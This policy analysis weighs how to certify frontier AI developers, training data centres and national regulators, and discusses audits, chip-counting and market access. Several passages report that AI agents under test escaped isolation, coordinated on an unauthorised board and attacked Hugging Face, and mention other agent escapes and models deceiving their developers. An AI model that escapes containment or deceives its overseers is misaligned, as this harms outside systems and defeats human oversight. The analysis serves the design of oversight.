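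Members of both parties in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would impose duties that depend on a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Under both the bill and the draft, independent verification organisations would check developers' safety work.

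The FRONTIER Act would also place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An embedded evaluator could watch D decide whether to start a training run or release a model, instead of reading the minutes months later. This resembles the continuous oversight of AAL-3. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology co-wrote a paper warning of capture, the tendency of examiners to adopt the interests of the companies they examine, according to the same article. An evaluator who works beside D's engineers every day is at greater risk of capture than one who visits, so an international scheme would need to rotate its evaluators and pay them from a source other than D.

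The bill's effect on state laws is unsettled. The first version would have stopped states from adding audit requirements. In November a sponsor published a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An international certificate for developers would raise the same question of whether stricter local rules could stand. If it set only a minimum, B could also run its own search for hidden loyalties to A, but D might face several audits again.

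The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September, is voluntary. Besides the external auditor and the board committee, it calls for internal controls and a team inside each company to check them. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both announce successful audits after very different examinations, and a foreign government would have no way to compare them.

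Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed a much stricter system in which AI companies would need a public charter to operate, modelled on those of national banks, and executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework that she has not introduced as a bill. Such a charter would license the whole company, so losing it would stop all of its AI work.

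### The Hugging Face break-in

A release certificate can miss harm that AI models cause during testing, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated during the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

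A release certificate would not have covered these agents, which no customer was using. Requiring more tests of dangerous abilities could cause more accidents of this kind if nobody checks where developers run the tests.

A process audit might not have prevented the attack. At AAL-1, an auditor would probably have read that the agents were isolated and believed it. At AAL-2, an auditor could have tested the isolation by trying to send a message from one agent to another, or from an agent to the internet. If either message had got through, OpenAI would have had a reason to stop and repair the system. But AAL-2 covers only a sample of a company's work, so the auditor might not have examined the test computers. At AAL-3, continuous monitoring would have had a good chance of detecting the unauthorised traffic during the attack.

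The audit would probably have helped most with detection. An auditor who asked how OpenAI would know if an agent left its test environment might have exposed the weakness that let a week pass before the company identified its own agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports escapes at other developers, including four cases at Anthropic and an incident at Meta. Auditors who had seen this failure at one company could look for it at the next.

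### Following the rules and still building something dangerous

The main objection to certifying developers is that a company can follow its own process and still build a dangerous model. Suppose D's framework allowed 400 correct answers to the virus questions instead of 75. D could then release M with a score of 310, and an honest auditor would find that D had followed its framework. The Illinois law allows this because it requires a developer to describe its thresholds but does not set them. The law also lets a developer loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

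ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, acknowledges that three states now have laws on frontier safety frameworks, but argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This is an advocate's summary, but the incentive to weaken commitments is obvious. If D's competitors release a model that scores 100, D can match them by raising its limit.

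Certification should cover the framework itself as well as the company's compliance with it. An international standard could set the limit at 75 for every developer, so D would lose its certificate if it raised its limit to 400. The developer's certificate would then depend partly on tests of its models, which is reasonable because a safety process should produce safe models. The auditor would check how D obtained the scores, including those for versions it never released.

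This works less well for dangers that nobody can yet measure reliably. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers disagree about how to recognise a model that deceives its developers, and about what laboratory evidence of deception means. For such risks, the standard could require D to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and let the auditor reject it. Two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about the same case, so the certificate would be less reliable on these risks than on the virus questions.

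Even a good process will sometimes miss a danger, though tests of M before release could miss it too. D's process also determines what happens afterwards, such as whether an engineer can raise the alarm and whether someone has the authority to shut M down. A certifier can check those arrangements before anyone knows what the danger will be. But a hospital in B wants to know how M behaves on a ward, and it would learn little about that from a good report on D.

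A certificate also needs consequences. Bogen said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, and pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. The maximum penalty in Illinois rises from $1 million to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The higher figure is less than 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that needs an audit. Losing access to State B's market would cost D much more, so conditional market access would give an international certificate more force than these fines would.

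### An international body over the developers

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict the use of AI. Altman said at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need something like the IAEA. OpenAI has also endorsed the third-party reviews in the FRONTIER Act, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported.

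An authority with those powers could do most of what Brundage and colleagues want from an auditor, and its approval would carry weight outside the United States. But the comparison with the IAEA is limited, because IAEA inspectors count nuclear material and visit declared sites to check that states are not diverting the material to weapons. They do not certify that a power company is well managed, which is harder to measure and easier to dispute.

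Counting would also help auditors detect a secret training run, the most serious way a developer could deceive them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company's declared projects with records of all the computing power it used. D could alter its own records, so the chips in Facility F would provide better evidence. But if another company operates F, an auditor with full access to D might have no right to enter F.

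## Certifying training facilities

A developer needs tens of thousands of chips to train one of the largest AI models, and those chips have to be kept somewhere. An international body that certified a training facility could send inspectors there, whichever company had rented the chips.

### Why data centres suit inspection

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared frontier AI to nuclear energy because training depends on huge, visible and expensive equipment. He estimated that if training runs kept growing at the same rate, one in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. An international body would have to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers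 Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, estimates how small a data centre must be to escape notice. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sites with more than 100,000 are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies could probably find sites of around 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites of 1,000 and think that anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. F's 40,000 chips are about as fast as H100s, so State B could probably locate F without help.

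Inspectors can also count chips without examining any model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a list of who owns which chips much less sensitive than a record of what the chips compute, which would include weights and training methods. They also prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space.

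An inspector at F could also learn of a training run while it was still going on, so the certificate would cover the unfinished and unreleased models that a release certificate misses.

### What the certificate would say

F's certificate would cover a set period, such as a year. It would state that the operator had accounted for all 40,000 chips and that nobody had used them for undeclared training above the compute threshold. It could also state that the operator protected the building and its servers adequately against theft.

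The security claim would need the same kind of audit as D. The certifier could use the five-level security scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A good result would apply only to F, so D could still lose the weights from its offices in State A.

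The claim about undeclared training is the most valuable to B, and the hardest to check.

### How inspectors would check for undeclared training

Baker and colleagues work out how a government could check such a claim when the other side is determined to cheat. First, F's operator would report its chips, and each tenant would report its large computing jobs, along with the code, the data and the resulting weights. The tenants would load these files onto computers that both sides had secured, and the inspectors would receive only a short result, such as pass or fail.

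To check whether D described M's training truthfully, inspectors would pick a stretch of it at random, say one hour on day 40, and repeat it. A secured cluster of 400 similar chips would need about four days to redo an hour of F's work. If running D's code and data from the weights at the start of that hour produced weights very close to those at the end, D's description would probably be accurate. A fabricated training history might pass this test, so Baker and colleagues call for further tests to detect fabrication.

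A truthful declaration can still describe a forbidden job, so inspectors would also check the declared work against the rules. If the rules set a maximum score on the virus questions, the secured computers could test M on them without revealing its weights.

Inspectors would then compare F's capacity with its tenants' declarations to look for undeclared jobs. At their usual speed, F's chips can perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Suppose D declares 1.7 × 10²⁶ for M, and the other tenants declare 3.6 × 10²⁶ between them. That leaves 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained, enough for another frontier model. The chips may have been idle for part of the year, but idle chips draw less power, so electricity records would help to show whether they were. D could also hide a second run by exaggerating how much compute M needed, so inspectors would question any declared job that seemed unnecessarily slow.

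Finally, inspectors would look for chips outside F. They could trace a random sample from the factory to the current owner, and eventually to destruction. A company could cheat by defeating only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues judge a scheme by its weakest check.

They describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers of verification. In 2025 some layers were much closer to ready than others.

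| Layer | What it would show at F | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A signed record of each job | Existing versions are probably not secure enough | Researchers with small budgets have broken similar features, and a flaw may mean replacing the chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared jobs | Needs new devices | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
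| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Roughly how much work the chips did | Needs new devices and a secured cluster | Small hidden jobs fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a hidden run or missing chips | Usable | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Usable | Staff may lie convincingly |
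| National intelligence | Secret runs at F and secret sites elsewhere | Usable | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

### Existing equipment and new devices

Inspectors could do a lot at F without new devices. They could count chips, match serial numbers against the makers' sales records, install cameras and seals, and read the electricity meters. The IAEA already works this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Inspectors could also talk to staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, so a secret run of that size would require many people to keep quiet, though that number would fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

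These methods would support the chip count well. They would provide some evidence about undeclared training, but a determined operator could tell only a few trusted engineers and label the work as something harmless.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if governments adopted them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Under their plan, engineers would design simple devices that do nothing except verification and install them in data centres. Governments would also build a data centre that all sides had inspected, where the verification analysis could run without exposing anyone's secrets.

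Baker and colleagues think that a precise estimate of F's computing may require a separate sensor for each chip, or 40,000 sensors. Using one sensor per 32-chip rack would take only 1,250 but leave a wider margin of error. Relying on the chips themselves instead could be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

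Scher and colleagues offer a blunter interim solution. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off, which inspectors can confirm much more easily. F's operator would lose a great deal of money, so the rule is realistic only for very worried governments.

Until the new devices exist, F's certificate should state that inspectors accounted for all the chips and found no evidence of undeclared training, not that none occurred.

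### Supporting national rules or limiting training

Belfield and MIRI would both inspect data centres, but for different purposes. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to help countries regulate frontier AI and harmonise their rules. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as guard against its dangers. Countries would require companies to notify them before any training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP and, in time, to submit a risk assessment. M's run would need both the notification and the risk assessment, but it could go ahead.

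The agency would first compare companies' published documents with their obligations, then try remote monitoring with cryptographic methods that do not reveal the content of a computation. It would send auditors to the largest data centres only in the last phase, when they might examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring features. Belfield expects the first members to be US allies, because distrust between the United States and China could keep China out.

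Belfield would enforce the system through the chip trade. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would not sell large quantities of the latest chips to a state that did not comply with the agency's standards. Inspectors would examine companies and data centres, but the state would gain or lose access to chips. He describes the difference between his agency and the IAIO, which would certify jurisdictions, as a matter of degree.

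MIRI's draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and M's run used 170 times that amount. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only approved training methods. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have to submit a register of these chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

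The threshold largely determines how sensitive inspections must be. F could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. A hidden run at Belfield's threshold would use about 16 per cent of F's annual capacity, while one at MIRI's would use 0.16 per cent. Power sensors could plausibly reveal the larger discrepancy, but the smaller one would probably fall within the margin of error, so inspectors would need secure chips or a constant presence to find it.

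MIRI's low limit also brings in thousands of small sites. But Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody can say in advance how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they want a margin in case better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute.

A ban does make one part of the inspectors' work easier. Under MIRI's treaty, they could slow the connections between F's chips so that the chips could run existing models but not easily train large new ones. Belfield's agency could not do this, because F would be allowed to train frontier models and inspectors would have to tell declared training from undeclared training. Even so, certifying individual facilities fits Belfield's plan better, because the checks could tolerate much larger errors.

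### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA began with something close to certification of individual facilities. Its first safeguards, the rules and inspections that detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They applied only to the reactors and fuel that a government had agreed to submit, often because the supplier insisted. A country could therefore have both inspected and uninspected reactors.

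The NPT changed this. In the early 1970s the IAEA approved a model agreement, INFCIRC/153. A country without nuclear weapons that joined the treaty now had to declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and inspectors checked the government's accounts against what they found. The IAEA could ask to look elsewhere, but in practice its inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that governments had declared.

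Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly to check declared reactor fuel. Their reports on that fuel had been broadly correct but did not cover the buildings nearby.

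In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers in countries that accept it. Governments must report on more of their activities, including uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit places where the government has declared no nuclear material. The IAEA now assesses each country as a whole, combining inspection results with satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. It concludes that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force there and the evidence shows no sign of hidden activity.

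A scheme that certified only declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's early mistake. F's certificate could be accurate while a company trained a dangerous model at an undeclared data centre nearby. The scheme might even encourage this, because a company with something to hide would avoid F. Inspectors would therefore need a register of chips, access to trade and electricity records, and the right to visit suspicious undeclared buildings.

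They would have some advantages over the IAEA. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a register could follow new chips from the factory. Chips sold before the register began would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues argue that these will matter even when they are a small share of the total, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system. A company with 40,000 unregistered old chips could repeat M's training run, however many new chips were on the register.

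### Split runs, later training and dangerous models

D might be able to spread a training run across several smaller data centres that exchange results over the internet. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that inspections must cover small data centres as well as large ones. If certification applied only to sites with at least 10,000 chips, D could rent 8,000 at each of five sites and match F without using a certified building.

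Baker and colleagues deal with this by treating all the chips one organisation controls as a single cluster, even if they are in different places. The certifier would then need records for each tenant as well as each building. D could try to conceal its control by using several companies, but chip tracing would still work, and so would whistleblowing, because someone has to coordinate the run.

Developers also spend more and more compute after the initial training, on further training, called post-training, and on letting models reason for longer before they answer. MIRI would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the treaty. F could reach that limit in about 83 minutes. Scher and colleagues leave the ordinary use of existing models largely uncontrolled and say that limits on it would require more invasive measures.

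This is a real gap in a certificate for training. Once F had finished training M, it could run thousands of copies of M to attack foreign networks or do AI research, and the certificate would still be true. The certifier could require tenants to declare every large computing job, including those that run finished models. Baker and colleagues think several of their methods could be extended to cover large-scale use of models, but a few hundred chips running M for a criminal group would probably escape notice.

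The most serious objection is that F could pass every inspection and still produce a dangerous model. Its operator could account for every chip, D could declare M's training in full, and the weights could be secure, yet M might still answer 310 of the 500 virus questions correctly. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors verify a technical rule perfectly, someone must still show that the rule prevents the harm. Similarly, inspectors might have classed OpenAI's security test in July 2026 as a declared job until the agents broke out.

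Inspectors could add safety tests to the facility certificate, as Baker and colleagues' method allows, but they would then be certifying the model rather than the facility where D trained it. Unlike tests of a model, facility inspections can show whether D's list of models is complete, and so whether D is hiding a more dangerous successor to the M that evaluators tested. A facility certificate is therefore useful to B mainly as a supplement to a certificate for M or D.

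### Facility F in State C

F's location adds a legal problem because State A's laws bind D but give A's officials no right to enter a building in State C. F's operator could invite international inspectors in, but C would have to let them into the country and prevent the operator from withdrawing permission halfway through an inspection. Scher and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips apart from other equipment where possible, since mixing them makes checks harder. C would have its own reasons to want them apart, since its ministries and banks may also rent computers in the building.

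C might see little benefit in agreeing, because it has no frontier developer and F earns money from companies like D. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries that attract AI companies with weak rules as tax havens attract money. His remedy is to stop selling them advanced chips. That threat would be strong for C, because chips become outdated within a few years and F would lose its customers if it could not replace them.

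C might not need to join a whole treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. C could make a similar arrangement that gives inspectors access to F and to records of chips entering the country.

Suppose the inspectors then found 10²⁶ FLOP that nobody could explain. D or another tenant might have trained a secret model, or the operator might have sold the time privately. C's government might have known. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring both the operator and the host government to report violations, since they should notice them before an international inspector does. If neither reported the unexplained compute, that would count as evidence against them. But if C's regulator had two employees and no engineer, its silence would prove very little, so the inspectors would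 also have to assess whether the regulator could have detected a violation.

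## Certifying national regulatory regimes

To certify a national regime, an international body would check whether a state has the staff and powers to regulate AI companies, and whether it uses them. If State C's regulator has two employees and no engineer, inspecting Facility F won't fix that. Only C's government can hire more staff, send them into the building against the operator's wishes, fine the company or close it down.

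### What the IAIO would check

The IAIO that Trager and colleagues proposed would certify a state only if it had put the international standards into its own law and could reliably enforce them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says a state could fail because its rules are too lax or because it does not enforce them.

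Each state could choose how to apply the standards. As one possibility, Trager and colleagues sketched three licences that the IAIO could require every state to issue.

| Licence | Threshold in 2023 | What the holder would have to do | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and chips; have the model evaluated; prevent copying and dangerous modification | D, for Model M (170 times the threshold) |
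| AI firm | Training above a set amount of compute, with no figure | Show that its systems are secure, follow guidance on sharing models and document its past compliance | D |
| Data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for all chips; protect models from theft; turn away unlicensed firms and projects; report frontier training and high-risk use | F's operator (40 times the threshold) |

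State A's regulator would license D and M, and State C's regulator would license F. The IAIO would not issue licences itself. The two regulators would need to work together, because F's operator could not accept D's training run without knowing that A had licensed D.

Trager and colleagues' threshold for models, 10²⁴ FLOP, is now far below the ones that lawmakers use. The Illinois law starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times higher. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust their figure as algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 would take about 3 × 10²² in 2026. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should therefore fall, while one meant to catch only the leading companies should rise.

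Officials from the International AI Organization (IAIO) could read a country's statutes in a week, but finding out whether its regulator can do its job would take much longer. Trager and colleagues want regulators to be able to check that a company trained its model on the chips it declared. Baker and colleagues think this check will require new devices. The IAIO could also ask how many licences the country had refused, how it learned of its last three incidents, and what it did about them.

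If certification covered national regimes, a country's own regulator would inspect its developers. No foreign inspector would need to see their training methods, and the regulator could act on a violation immediately. By contrast, the IAEA has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, a process that Trager and colleagues call highly politicised and too slow for AI.

The proposal covers only civilian AI, which leaves out systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. If A's army trained its own version of M, A could keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept this because private companies do most frontier development and military agreements would take longer. For a rival such as State B, however, the exclusion is large.

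### Conditional market access

States need a reason to seek certification, and conditional market access could give them one. Members of the scheme would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips, models and other AI products.

Because D trained M in C, hospitals in B could buy M only if A and C both held certificates. If C lost its certificate because its regulator had a staff of two, D would lose its customers in B through no fault of its own. D would then press C to hire engineers, or train its next model somewhere else.

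Trager and colleagues would extend the import rule beyond AI products by requiring that any AI used in developing a product come from a certified state. A tractor could be illegal to import because its designers had used a model from an uncertified state, and a customs officer could not tell by inspecting the tractor. They concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. An importing state could enforce the rule against a company that sells access to a model, but for tractors it would probably have to rely on the manufacturer's word.

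Export rules are easier to enforce because chips are physical and few companies make them. Trager and colleagues point to existing arrangements that control exports of missile technology, chemicals and biological equipment. Their members tell one another about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut each other, so a buyer that one member has refused cannot simply buy from another.

Trade bans usually suffer from free-riding. Suppose State E has no AI law and sells a cheap model. If State B bans it, B's companies pay $2 billion a year more for an alternative, while every country shares the safety benefit, so each state would rather let others enforce the ban.

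Trager and colleagues would make enforcing the import ban a condition of certification. If B, a certified state, kept buying from uncertified E, B would lose its own certificate, and the other members would have to stop buying AI products from B. If B sells them $30 billion of these products a year, enforcing the ban would cost it much less than losing those sales. Members who wanted to exempt E would have to agree to change the rules, and the difficulty of reaching such an agreement makes enforcement more likely.

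Someone still has to withdraw B's certificate. The other members could easily do this to a small state, but if B were the largest market, they might lose more than B would. Trager and colleagues concede that the stricter version would take more political will to launch. They also warn that if a few key markets left, others might follow, and the scheme would at best fall back to one in which each state decided for itself whether to enforce. They say that a similar condition has worked well in parts of maritime regulation, but few maritime rules would require a government to cut off a product that its own hospitals and ministries use every day.

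### States without their own inspectors

Country C might never be able to afford a good AI regulator. Trager and colleagues suggest that an International AI Organization (IAIO) could monitor companies for states that ask it to. IAIO engineers would examine company F, and C would impose any penalties. C would save the cost of building and updating an agency and protecting the sensitive data it collected. The IAIO could also send experts to help C build its own regulator.

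Outside monitoring might also make C's claims more believable. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, comparing his inspectors to lift inspectors. Nobody would put the same trust in a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest. If IAIO engineers missed a hall of chips at F, the IAIO would have to consider its own mistake when it next reviewed C. It could use separate staff for the two jobs, or have another organisation review its monitoring. The service would also not help C if C's government ignored the engineers' findings. Trager and colleagues would therefore have C certified only if the monitoring were credibly connected to C's power to punish.

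They also consider making IAIO monitoring compulsory for some states, as a condition of trade. They expect this to be controversial. It could also make the certificate less attractive, because a state would have to accept foreign inspectors even after passing.

### Audits in aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three international bodies that already audit states. ICAO checks whether each government can oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft and air traffic services. Its auditors review the country's aviation law and practical matters such as licensing and how officials resolve safety problems. ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance and can declare a "Significant Safety Concern" if it doubts that a government can oversee its aviation industry properly.

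ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national authorities can. The US FAA's International Aviation Safety Assessment programme examines whether another country's regulator meets ICAO standards for overseeing airlines. It does not assess each airline, but if the regulator falls short, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

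The FAA's programme shows how a state could use an international certificate and still make its own checks. Trager and colleagues think this could suit a government that knows something about AI risks but will not share it with an international body. But if every large market ran its own assessment, A would have to satisfy several sets of foreign officials, and the IAIO's certificate would matter less.

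The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits whether member states comply with its rules but cannot punish those that don't. Other states use its findings, and may detain ships from a state that falls short or refuse to let them into port.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its mutual evaluations, assessors examine a country's laws and separately judge how well the authorities carry them out, using 11 "immediate outcomes" that a working system should achieve. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which Trager and colleagues treat as its version of certification.

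The IAIO could write similar outcomes for AI, for example that the regulator learns of a stolen model within days and that no company can train above the threshold without a licence. B would learn more from evidence on these two points than from a copy of A's statute.

Governments also share more interests in aviation than in AI. Trager and colleagues observe that the major powers share an interest in safe flying and in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, which has helped ICAO and the IAEA. With AI, they also have to worry about leakage.

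### Do audits change conduct?

The Kyrgyz Republic is an encouraging case of an audit leading to practical help. ICAO audited its aviation oversight in 2016 and found a serious safety concern. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. ICAO later announced that the country had resolved the concern. But this is ICAO's account of its own success, and one case cannot show that audits generally reduce accidents.

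Aviation's overall safety is not good evidence that ICAO's audits work either, because their contribution is hard to separate from that of others. Trager and colleagues, who interviewed a senior British aviation safety official, attribute much of the direct effect on safety to national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together.

Money laundering offers a clearer comparison, because the FATF grades law and practice separately. In a 2022 review of its own evaluations, the FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to investigate and prosecute major cross-border cases. Pressure from the evaluations probably contributed to the new laws, but enforcement improved much less.

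Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who concluded that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. This finding weakly supports conditional market access. Treaties that govern trade may succeed because their members want to trade, and a safety treaty that uses trade restrictions as a punishment could be less effective.

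The IAIO should therefore expect states to pass the legal half of its test well before they pass the practical half.

### The EU in late 2026

The EU would probably come closest to passing. Its AI Act requires companies with very capable general-purpose models to have outside experts test them, to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases.

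So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents escaped from tests, but it had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

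The Commission sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the AI Office still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. An IAIO auditor should take this admission seriously, because a regulator cannot restrict or recall a model over an incident it does not know about.

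The AI Office is also small. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. An IAIO auditor would ask whether 36 people could examine several frontier models at once while investigating an accident.

Some legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers the attack on Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale and the attack began in a test. A Commission official said that the Act applies once a model has escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies could challenge this interpretation in court.

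Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so a certificate for the EU would provide little information about them. The AI Office can demand documents from a Californian company that sells in Europe, but it cannot send inspectors into the company's offices in California without American consent.

### The United States in late 2026

The United States has many of the leading developers but no federal law that specifically requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Lee and Hedlin make this point in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an article on US-Chinese cooperation, and add that the industry still largely regulates itself. The White House accord is voluntary. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot make companies follow its recommendations.

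State laws such as Illinois's fill part of the gap. The IAIO would have to decide whether to count them, and it should be cautious about doing so because only the federal government controls foreign trade. Illinois could meet every safety standard and still be unable to ban imports from uncertified countries.

CAISI, the American federal testing centre, has a budget of $15 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, although Lee and Hedlin cite figures showing that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers only one. D's research budget of $900 million is 60 times CAISI's.

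Congress is considering bills that would give the government more power over AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and pause advanced development until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public from AI.

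House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer before the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, meets on 3 January 2027. The bill would give the testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is preparing a version with broader incident reporting and may proceed without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

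An auditor would need to read the details of any new law. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down their most powerful systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test of an unreleased model, so the shutdown power might not apply to a similar attack.

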